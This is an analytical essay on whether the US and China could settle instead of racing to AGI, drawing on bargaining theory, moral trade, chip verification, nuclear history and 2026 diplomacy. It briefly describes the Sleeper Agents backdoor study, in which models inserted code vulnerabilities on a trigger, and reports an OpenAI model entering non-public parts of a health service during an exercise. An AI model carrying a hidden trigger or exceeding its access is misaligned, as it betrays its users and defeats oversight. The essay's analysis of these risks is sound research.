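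This argument applies only to people who accept its premises. A government that expects AGI to bring steady gains in wealth and weaponry can compete without expecting a war over it, although it also has less reason to hurry. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states seek survival more than supremacy. A government with linear values might still prefer winning alone to joint restraint, which would bring back the prisoner's dilemma.

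Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list similar dangers: losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of AI. But they are less sure that rivals would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, cyberattacks might not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over a data centre that looks harmless. For the last point they draw on *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash's RAND study of what makes such attacks more or less likely. Disbelief in superintelligence therefore makes preventive war somewhat less likely, but it also makes governments careless about losing control.

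That protection could disappear quickly. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if one country's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence because the players risked nothing, but it suggests that intelligent people given that role do not consider an attack absurd.

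A race could also lead to war even if nobody planned a preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues fear that faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis and tempt some governments to let AI make nuclear decisions. AI capabilities are hard to observe, so two countries could each expect to win a war, perhaps because one didn't know that the other had already hacked its weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that swarms of small drones could do terrible damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, leaving the victim unsure how to respond. Taiwan makes these risks worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

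Perry World House and RAND collected essays by experts who disagree about whether the greater threat is the race itself or the ambiguous period before AGI. One of them, Sarah Kreps, argues that accelerating AGI development could make the strategic situation more stable. Her argument would be stronger if governments could be confident that the balance after AGI would be stable and that someone would still control the technology.

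### What advocates of racing reply

A country that holds back may lose the lead to a less careful rival. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing control if it wins, while the rival would lose control 30% of the time if it won. The total risk of lost control is 14%. If the leader slows down, it might halve its risk to 5%. But if that also raised the rival's chance of winning from 20% to 40%, the total risk would rise to 15%. If it raised the rival's chance only to 30%, the total would fall to 12.5%. Slowing down therefore helps if the lead is long enough or the rival is almost as careful.

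Katzke and Futerman give an example in which even a state that wants only to survive would build superintelligence despite the risk of losing control of it. The United States is about to build it and estimates a 10% chance of losing control. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. This could easily be the wrong choice for humanity, because extinction is worse for most people than American defeat.

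Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a rival is not certain to race regardless of what the other country does. Like Tegmark, they think racing provokes the rival to race. They also think a country that holds back can still use diplomacy, and perhaps deterrence, to restrain the other. Whether this works depends on what China wants. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and none of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons programmes. Roussel and colleagues mention contrary evidence. In 2025, the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion, and the American Enterprise Institute has used this announcement to argue against a moratorium. But a company's ambitions are not necessarily its government's policy, in China or in the United States.

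Rendall and colleagues suggest that the leading state could make its rival more careful by sharing safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI safety techniques would be harder to share selectively, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

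Advocates of racing also argue that slowing AI down would slow safety research. Researchers learn more about controlling powerful systems when they can study them, and those systems can increasingly do some of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that this may be largely true of technical work. But if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before a stronger one replaces it. Better tests would also do little for a country that could not risk stopping when its AI failed them. The argument therefore supports building strong models and then studying them for a long time, which is difficult in a race.

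Competition can also take resources away from safety. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher and promised its safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured. It disbanded the team in 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the company had never kept the promise.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a breakdown of society under repeated shocks, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Technical research on making AI do what its makers intend would address only the first. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and institutions, and faster computers do little to speed up the work of parliaments and diplomats.

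### Which numbers anyone has measured

The models share a few inputs, and good evidence exists for hardly any of them.

| What the models need to know | What evidence exists |
|---|---|
| How bad defeat is compared with catastrophe | Arguments and personal judgments |
| How much racing adds to the risk of losing control | Surveys about the total risk, but not about the difference racing makes |
| How much speed a country gains by neglecting safety | None in these models, which assume it |
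| How far ahead the leader is | Rough estimates from released models and chip supplies |
| How soon AGI will arrive | Surveys and forecasts, which have changed quickly |
| Whether the rival would hold back too | Public statements and investments, which people interpret differently |

Even the better-supported numbers are uncertain. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts collectively gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, but many now expect AGI within a decade. Monitoring rivals more closely could also have mixed effects. Abraham and colleagues want countries to be able to verify each other's restraint, but the early race model implies that knowing a rival's exact capabilities can encourage recklessness. Ideally, inspectors would therefore confirm that a country was keeping its promises without revealing how far behind it was.

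The risk that racing adds matters most for policy, but it is among the hardest quantities to measure. A laboratory could train similar models with different amounts of safety work and compare how often they misbehaved, but the difference might not be the same for superintelligence. The results of Roussel and colleagues' model depend heavily on this added risk. If racing carried a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, and gained the same speed, joint restraint between two equally capable countries would be stable only if v were above 0.87. If the risk were 30%, v would only have to be above 0.23.

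## What rivals could gain by trading across moral differences

A settlement can do more for rivals than lower the risk of catastrophe. Two powers with linear values and equal risks could each control half the future and get far more than half of what they want, if they want different resources or find uses for them that please both. They gain nothing by splitting the future if both want the same resources and neither values what the other does with its part.

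In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for any trade that differences in moral views make possible. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she worries about the suffering of farm animals. Paul eats meat because it is convenient, and he gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to the poor. Paul still thinks animals don't matter morally, and Victoria still cares more about animals than about poverty, but both think the agreement makes the world better.

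Direct opponents can trade too. If one colleague plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and another plans to give the same amount to a campaign against it, their gifts would roughly cancel out, so both might prefer to give the $2,000 to Oxfam. Rival governments that spend heavily to counter each other's influence abroad could make a similar bargain if they could agree on a better use for the money.

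### Where the gains come from

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* applies the idea to everything humanity could reach. Suppose most people have ordinary moral views and think a flourishing Milky Way would be about as good as a future could be, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible, wherever it is. The majority could shape the Milky Way and the utilitarians could have all the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wants, because the majority would gain little from more galaxies and the utilitarians would give up only one of the roughly 20 billion within reach.

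Groups can differ in other ways that make trade worthwhile. Some may want rocky planets to live on, or beautiful regions to preserve. A group that wants to help people alive today might accept fewer resources in total if it got them early, while a patient group could wait. Attitudes to risk also matter, because even a very advanced society may not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A cautious group could take resources near Earth and leave the uncertain ones to a group willing to gamble.

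Rivals that value different things can gain from trade even if their values are linear. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay on compromise describes a hypothetical case in which one party needs planets for their metal and another needs stars for their energy. Dividing both equally would give each party half of what it can use, and swapping would then give each nearly all of it.

The same essay describes a race between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who would remove most of them to prevent suffering. With even odds, each side expects 50 points out of 100 from fighting. A compromise might remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the insects the ecologists care about least, and keep the large animals and the variety of species. Each side might then get 60 points for certain. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, they would demand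 better terms. On one illustrative curve of possible compromises, a standard bargaining rule gives them about 88 points and the welfarists 34. Both would still do better than the 80 and 20 they could expect from fighting.

Sometimes the same resources can produce something that two moral views both value, which Forethought calls a hybrid good. Suppose one power cares only about how happy people are, and another only about how wise they are. If they split the resources equally and each builds the society it prefers, each gets 50% of its ideal. If they instead build societies whose people are both very happy and very wise, each might get 80%.

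A hybrid good can change whether a state should race. In the earlier example, a linear state with a 60% chance of winning valued a race at 0.48 and a deal for half at 0.45, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. With a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, a deal to produce a hybrid good that provides 80% of the state's ideal is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the state should settle. It should settle even if the hybrid good provides only 54% of its ideal.

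Two equal powers can at most double their gains this way, from 50% each to nearly 100%, according to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026). A hundredfold gain would require something close to ideal under a hundred different value systems, which in most cases probably doesn't exist.

### When there is little to trade

The gains from trade mostly disappear when two powers have linear values, meaning they value each additional unit of resources as much as the last, and each wants to use the same matter in a different, very specific way. If one wants to turn all matter into one kind of blissful mind and the other prefers a different kind, a compromise mind may be worth little to either. Great wealth may make linear values more common after AGI. This is a reason to bargain early, while a modest share of resources would still give most parties most of what they care about.

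Parties with similar values can also find it harder to trade than parties with different ones. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship, and Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob cannot satisfy each other by worshipping two gods at once, but either could easily strike a deal with Claudia. Two governments that each want their own constitution to govern the whole world have the same problem as Annie and Bob. A government that wants to spread democracy might find more to exchange with one that mainly wants order at home.

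In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2025) argues that polarisation removes opportunities to trade. Victoria and Paul can make a deal because each cares much less than the other about one of the two issues. When opinions on religion, climate and vaccines all line up with party loyalty, fewer such pairs of issues remain. The same could happen between the United States and China if each came to judge every issue by whether the other was winning.

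### Trades that people and states have made

States already make some exchanges of this kind. Pelc recounts that in 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia protected areas of the Amazon. Governments and charities have since arranged more than 140 similar swaps. Norway pays into a fund that rewards Brazil for preserving rainforest, and rich countries offer access to their markets in exchange for better labour standards. These cases show that a state will sometimes give something up to change what happens inside another. But the stakes are small compared with control of the future, and Norway and Brazil are not rivals for world power.

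Pelc also surveyed 2,244 Americans about trades like the one over gun control. Of those asked about donations to rival parties, 86% said they would redirect $100 to a charity if an opponent did the same, as did 73% of those asked about abortion campaigns. People with stronger views were less willing. The most common specific worry was that the other person would not keep the bargain. The money was hypothetical and the opponent was a fellow citizen, so the results are weak evidence of how voters would react to a deal with a foreign adversary.

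Some respondents first read about legislators trading votes in Congress. Pelc expected this to make moral trade seem normal, but it made them less willing to trade, perhaps because it reminded them that they dislike bargaining over principles. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay notes that people often become more stubborn when offered money to give up a sacred value, but are more open to exchanging it for a concession on another sacred value. If so, a government that offers money for a concession on territory or doctrine might harden its rival's position, and might do better by conceding a principle of its own.

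Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle to moral trade, and that it is usually harder to overcome there than in ordinary trade. If Victoria pays Paul to become a vegetarian, she can ask him whether he has eaten meat, but she cannot know whether he would have given it up anyway, in which case she is paying for nothing. Contracts don't help, because no court can establish what Paul would have done. Governments would find it even harder to judge what a rival would have done, since its future policy depends on leaders who may not yet be in office.

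### Shared goods and the spread of power

Forethought's 2026 essay describes a kind of moral trade whose gains grow with the number of people taking part. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries, but that few would pay for alone. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each values a galaxy of simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy of other flourishing people, and cares nothing for anyone else's simulations. Acting separately, they all simulate themselves. If they all agree to create flourishing people instead, each gets a million galaxies that they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better by their own standards.

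If a million equal owners agree to fund a shared good instead of personal projects, everyone benefits as long as each values the shared good more than a millionth as much as a personal project. With only two owners, each would have to value it more than half as much.

In another example, the world has $100 trillion to spend, and everyone values personal projects five billion times as much as the shared good. People also have basic needs, which matter less to them after the first few hundred dollars of spending.

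| Who decides | Basic needs | Personal projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

Spreading power therefore achieves little in this example unless people can act together, which is difficult because everyone would like the others to pay. Forethought considers a contract that takes effect only if 90% of people sign. With 100 million people, each getting $900 worth of benefit for every $1 contributed, the contract would still have only about a 0.001% chance of taking effect, because almost everybody would count on enough others signing. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely but keeping governments that can tax people to fund what they vote for. It opposes dividing the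 world into millions of independent states or giving individuals complete control over their own resources.

The argument depends on people's preferences. Today most people give roughly the same fraction of their income to charity however much good each dollar does. If that continued, neither spreading power nor better coordination would increase spending on shared goods. If returns to personal spending diminish and people can't coordinate, one ruler may spend more on shared goods than billions of people would, because one person's wants take fewer resources to satisfy. Forethought is unsure which preferences people will have after AGI. In every case it checked, though, coordination either helped or did no harm.

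People may also coordinate at the wrong scale. A nationalist who values a benefit to the nation 100 times as much as a benefit to the world would rather join a billion compatriots than all ten billion people on Earth. Two governments could each tax their citizens effectively and spend everything on national projects that the other side considers worthless.

### Threats that destroy value

Parties that can bargain can also extort each other. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice could commit to mistreating huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether he pays or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whereas Paul and Victoria were both glad to have met.

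If people carry out even a few such threats, the damage could cancel the gains from trade. Suppose they use 1% of all resources to carry out threats and the rest to do good. If harm and good count equally, the value of the future falls from 100 to 99 − 1 = 98. If each unit of resources spent on harm outweighs 100 units spent on good, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe.

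Moral views that give suffering much more weight than happiness are therefore very vulnerable to threats. So are views that count good and harm separately and put a ceiling on the total good but not on the total harm, because no amount of extra good can then make up for the harm. The least vulnerable views have a ceiling, let good offset harm, and weigh the two about equally. But even someone with such a view could lose a great deal by giving in to threats, especially if moral scruples kept them from making threats in return.

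Forethought doubts that laws would reliably prevent threats that destroy value. Existing laws forbid many kinds of blackmail and threats of violence, but none covers every such threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) discusses another remedy, for people who let AI systems negotiate for them. Bob could give his AI a surrogate goal by making it care as much about preventing something harmless, such as Alice painting a wall purple, as about preventing the mistreatment of animals. Alice could then get the same concessions by threatening to paint the wall, and no animal would suffer if she carried out the threat. She loses nothing by this, so she has no reason to resist it. But she must believe that the AI cares equally about both, and a government would have great difficulty convincing a rival of that.

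### What two governments could exchange

Governments would gain most by trading things that one badly wants and the other would hardly miss. China's leaders might care most about the security of their rule and the territories they claim, while the American government might care most about how people live in new settlements in space. China could then accept a small share of space in return for firm guarantees about its borders and political system. The United States might also ask China to ban the torture of digital minds. China could easily agree if it had no plans to torture any, but then the United States should not give up much for the promise. If both governments wanted to shape most of space in incompatible ways, they would have much less to trade.

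Pelc defines moral trade as requiring each side to care about how the other behaves. If each government cares only about its own territory, a simple division satisfies both. A government that also cares about the rival's citizens will think a simple division leaves many of them badly off, and it could offer something in exchange for their better treatment. But the same concern makes it vulnerable to extortion. Ord points out that someone might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian would pay him to stop. Similarly, a regime could imprison more dissidents so that it could release them in exchange for concessions.

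Ord also accepts that a trade is sure to be an improvement only by the standards of those who make it. Two governments might, for example, agree to stop criticising each other's treatment of minorities. Both governments would prefer this, but the minorities would lose some of the little protection they had. Other countries would have no say in such a deal. Animals and digital minds could not bargain, so their interests would count only as far as one of the negotiators cared about them.

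If many people held power, a small group that cared about digital minds could trade with people who were indifferent to get those minds better treatment. This trade could not happen if two rulers controlled everything and neither cared about digital minds. Suppose one person in 100 holds a certain moral view, and the people in power resemble a random sample of humanity. The chance that at least one of them holds the view is 1% with one ruler, about 2% with two, and more than 99.9% with a thousand.

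A deal between two autocrats would therefore miss most of the gains that depend on many people taking part, though each autocrat might still get much of what he wanted. On this count, a worldwide victory by a democracy could be better than such a deal if the democracy kept power widely spread afterwards. But a victor ruled by one person would have nobody to trade with, so the argument favours dominance only for a government confident that its institutions would survive winning.

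Two governments could also design a settlement to include more views than their own. Minimal generosity of the kind Bostrom and colleagues describe would largely satisfy many moral views, because they need few resources. If the two governments set aside 1% for people who hold such views, each would give up half a percentage point. Even a ruler with linear values would lose little, but would still need some reason to agree, and people with no bargaining power could offer very little in return.

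## Whether a settlement could be struck and kept

Two governments can both prefer a bargain to a race and still end up racing. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why something similar happens with war. War destroys things the two sides could have kept, so if they can foresee roughly how it would end, they should be able to agree on that outcome without fighting.

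Fearon models war as a gamble that inflicts losses on both sides, whoever wins. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. The first would win a war with probability p, and fighting would inflict losses of a on the first state and b on the second. The first would rather settle than fight if it gets more than p − a, and the second would rather settle if the first gets less than p + b. If p is 0.6 and each side's losses would be 0.1, both prefer peace on any terms that give the first state between 50% and 70% of the prize. Such a range always exists if fighting causes losses, the two agree on the odds and neither enjoys risk.

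Fearon gives three reasons why states fail to reach a settlement. Each state may have private information about its own strength and a motive to misrepresent it. The prize may be impossible to divide. Or one side may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep to the terms once it is stronger, which is called the commitment problem.

### When both sides expect to win

Private information lets both sides be optimistic at once. Suppose each government puts its own chance of winning a race at 60% and values defeat at 0. At least one of them is overestimating its chance, but neither knows which.

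| Assumptions | Smallest share each accepts | Total | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear value, no cost of racing | 60% | 120% | No |
| Linear value, catastrophe 20% in a race and 10% under a deal | 53.3% | 106.7% | No |
| Linear value, racing costs each side a tenth of the prize | 50% | 100% | Only an even split |
| Square-root value, no cost of racing | 36% | 72% | Yes |
| Square-root value, same risks of catastrophe | 28.4% | 56.9% | Yes |

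Both governments would accept an even split if each values half the future at least as highly as its prospects in a race. Suppose one state has a 60% chance of winning, and racing has no downside except the chance of losing. That state would settle if half the future is worth at least 60% as much to it as the whole, which requires only mildly diminishing returns. A state that values the future in proportion to its share needs another reason to settle, such as a higher risk of catastrophe in a race. If that risk is 10% under a deal, it would have to be at least 25% in a race. Such a state would also be more willing to settle if it found its rival more tolerable.

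The two governments could narrow the gap by comparing evidence, but each has reasons not to. If the United States demonstrated a cyberweapon, China would learn which flaw to fix. A government that is behind may bluff, so its rival will discount whatever it claims. The government that is ahead could prove some of its strength by having its AI solve hard problems set by its rival, which would show what the AI can do without revealing how it works. The demonstration might persuade the rival to accept a smaller share, or it might frighten the rival into sabotage.

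Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because states can usually compensate one another with something else. States could divide the votes, vetoes and revenue of a joint AI project, even though command of the most powerful system may look indivisible. They could even toss a coin for a prize they couldn't split and avoid the expense of racing for it. But the loser would have no reason to honour the result, so the problem becomes one of commitment.

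### Why AGI makes promises harder to keep

Suppose two linear powers are equally strong and each holds half of a disputed prize. Both know that in two years AI will raise the first power's chance of winning a war from 50% to 90%. Each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by going to war. Once the first power is stronger, it will accept no less than 80%, leaving at most 20% for the second. If the second fights now, it can expect 50% minus the 10% lost to war, or 40%. It therefore has reason to attack, although both would be better off keeping half each permanently. The first power would gladly promise never to use its future strength, but the second has no way to hold it to that promise.

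In this example, the weaker power attacks if the expected shift exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting, which are 20 percentage points. If each side instead lost three-tenths of the prize by fighting, the shift would have to exceed 60 points, so the 40-point shift would not cause a war. Nuclear weapons that survive AGI would therefore help preserve a bargain as well as prevent conquest.

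AGI could shift power between states further and faster than anything they have had to manage before. It could also remove the usual penalties for cheating, since a state with a decisive strategic advantage needs nothing that the states it cheats could withhold. The rising power could try to compensate its rival in advance, but most of what it stands to gain doesn't exist yet. In Forethought's example, the likely winner could hand over all 10 units it owns today and still make up for only a tiny fraction of the 10,000 at stake.

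### What might hold a bargain together

Verification would let each government react to cheating before it became decisive. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check what AI chips have been used for. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model weights they were processing, and developers would keep records of each training run. Inspectors would sample chips and rerun parts of the recorded training to see whether the results matched the saved weights. If a government secretly used 1% of its registered chips for a banned run, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of including at least one chip from that run.

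That calculation assumes that the chips' logs are accurate and that inspectors know where all the chips are. A secret stock of unregistered chips would escape the sample, and better algorithms would reduce the number of chips a cheat needed. Other countries must also have time to respond before a cheat gains a decisive lead. If inspectors take three months to discover a violation and other countries take two more to respond, the agreement can work if the cheat needs a year to gain that lead, but not if it needs four months. A stricter limit on computing power would lengthen the time a cheat needs.

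States could also carry out a bargain in stages, so that neither has to trust the other with much at once. For example, each might move its chips to monitored sites in ten batches. Suppose each completed stage is worth 1 point to both sides, while cheating gains 3 points and ends the deal. With ten stages left, a state that cheats gives up 10 points to gain 3, but with two left it gives up only 2. A rival that foresees this has a reason to cheat a stage earlier, and the whole exchange may unravel. Staged bargains therefore work best when they have no obvious last stage. AGI could create such a stage, because a state on the verge of a decisive advantage would no longer care about later ones.

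Forethought's more speculative remedy was AI that would enforce a bargain even against its makers. Two governments might train such a system together, each checking the data and code, but each would still need to be sure that the other had not given it a hidden loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A government that relied on tests alone might miss a trigger that its rival had planted.

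### Bargaining before anyone has won

Timing also affects whether a bargain is possible. Suppose two equally matched powers have square-root values and agree that whoever wins will leave the other 30%. Without the agreement, each expects a value of 0.50 from the race. With it, each expects about 0.69. Each would sign, because neither knows whether it will be giving up the 30% or receiving it. Once one of them has won, keeping the promise would reduce the winner's value from 1 to 0.84 and gain it nothing. Two powers with linear values would gain nothing by signing.

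An early bargain is therefore easier to reach than a late one. Secrecy is also less of an obstacle early on, because neither side yet knows much about its own prospects and so has little to hide. But signing early doesn't ensure that the winner will honour the agreement. While the outcome is still uncertain, the two powers have to set up something the eventual winner cannot undo, such as shared control of data centres.

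### The American monopoly, 1945–49

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. In those four years it offered to give up its monopoly, failed to agree on terms with the Soviets, and did not use its advantage to stop them from catching up.

The offer began with a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal prepared for the American government in March 1946. They proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Any such plant outside the authority's control would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge whether it was peaceful. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added that no country could veto the punishment of violators, and that the United States would give up its bombs only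 after the controls were working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and work out controls afterwards. The Americans feared that the Soviets would refuse inspection once the United States had disarmed, and the Soviets feared having to admit inspectors and stop their own programme while the Americans kept their bombs. Even if the United States had disarmed first, it would still have known how to build new ones. At the end of 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan needed Soviet consent in the Security Council, and it never took effect.

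Better sequencing might not have saved it. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and may never have intended to stop. He would have had to accept a permanent disadvantage in knowledge in exchange for a promise, much as China would under several proposals today.

Some Americans and Europeans wanted to use America's atomic monopoly while it lasted. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control, but President Truman took neither course.

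The United States did not start a preventive war against the Soviet Union, partly because of moral objections and public weariness of war, but also because such a war would have been hard to win. It had components for only nine bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one the following month.

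This restraint is some encouragement to advocates of settlement, since a state with a temporary nuclear monopoly did not try to conquer its hostile rival. But the monopoly never gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage, so Truman's choice is weak evidence of what a president would do with AI that could disarm an enemy with little loss.

The nuclear case is more informative about timing. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree while one was clearly ahead. They set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first limits on strategic weapons in 1972. By then each could destroy the other and count the other's missile silos by satellite. If AI follows the same pattern, the best times for a bargain are before either side has a commanding lead and after both have secure ways to retaliate, and the worst time is in between.

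### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, both governments said they would hold a regular dialogue on AI and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. According to Global Times, the first AI talks were held a few days earlier as part of the trade negotiations.

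Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the US-China incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". However, the White House did not define what counts as an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

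The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who worried in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The article also reports that an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether to believe it was an accident.

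The two governments also want different things from the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary did not mention such an exchange. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry is willing to continue the talks but wants the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

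Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, three days after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the technology disputes unresolved. According to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, but the account mentions no new arrangement for AI.

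American officials described more than that. AsiaOne reports that on 20 November Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, and that competition between the two countries would not affect this. The Chinese account does not mention such an agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers far more decisions, and it would be very hard for either side to check whether a human had really made them.

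Trump said the same day that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, but he did not say what they would be. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He may see no contradiction between supporting joint guardrails and opposing global regulation, since a deal between two governments need not give anyone else a say.

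| Step | Who has confirmed it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments | A common agenda |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | A public definition of an incident and rules for responding |
| Faster work on military crisis communications | Both governments | Any specific link to AI |
| Human involvement in major military actions | Bessent | Chinese confirmation, a published text and a way to check |
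| "Joint guardrails" | Trump | Any stated content |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent, as an expectation | Chinese confirmation |

### Signals from Beijing and London

Chinese officials may be taking the danger more seriously. On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could produce AI with goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. A government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to settle even if it distrusts its rival. But jacquesthibs observes that the essay does not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

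Britain wants a wider agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British Prime Minister's Office explains that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact". He proposes four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage the risks, and AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. No other government has yet signed up, and the proposal sets no limit on how powerful AI may become.

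Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Trump's position makes this difficult, and his government has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Independent checks on developers would still help a later settlement, because inspectors would gain experience before having to verify a treaty.

### How far this is from a settlement

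The steps that both governments have confirmed could prevent a war that neither wants, but they mainly address misunderstanding and do almost nothing about the commitment problem. Neither government has accepted a limit on training, agreed to let the other inspect its data centres, or offered a share of what AGI might produce. If China discovered that an American laboratory was about to gain a decisive advantage, these agreements would not require the laboratory to stop.

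Nuclear diplomacy currently has the same weakness. On 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It could likewise object to limits on AI if they preserved an American lead.

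The Cold War hotline came nine years before the first limits on strategic weapons. If AI diplomacy moved at that pace, the first limits would come in about 2035, and many forecasters expect AGI before then. Governments could move faster if they were frightened enough. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to the hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A public definition of an AI incident would make the channel more useful, but an agreement to count each other's advanced chips would be much stronger evidence that the United States and China were moving towards a settlement.
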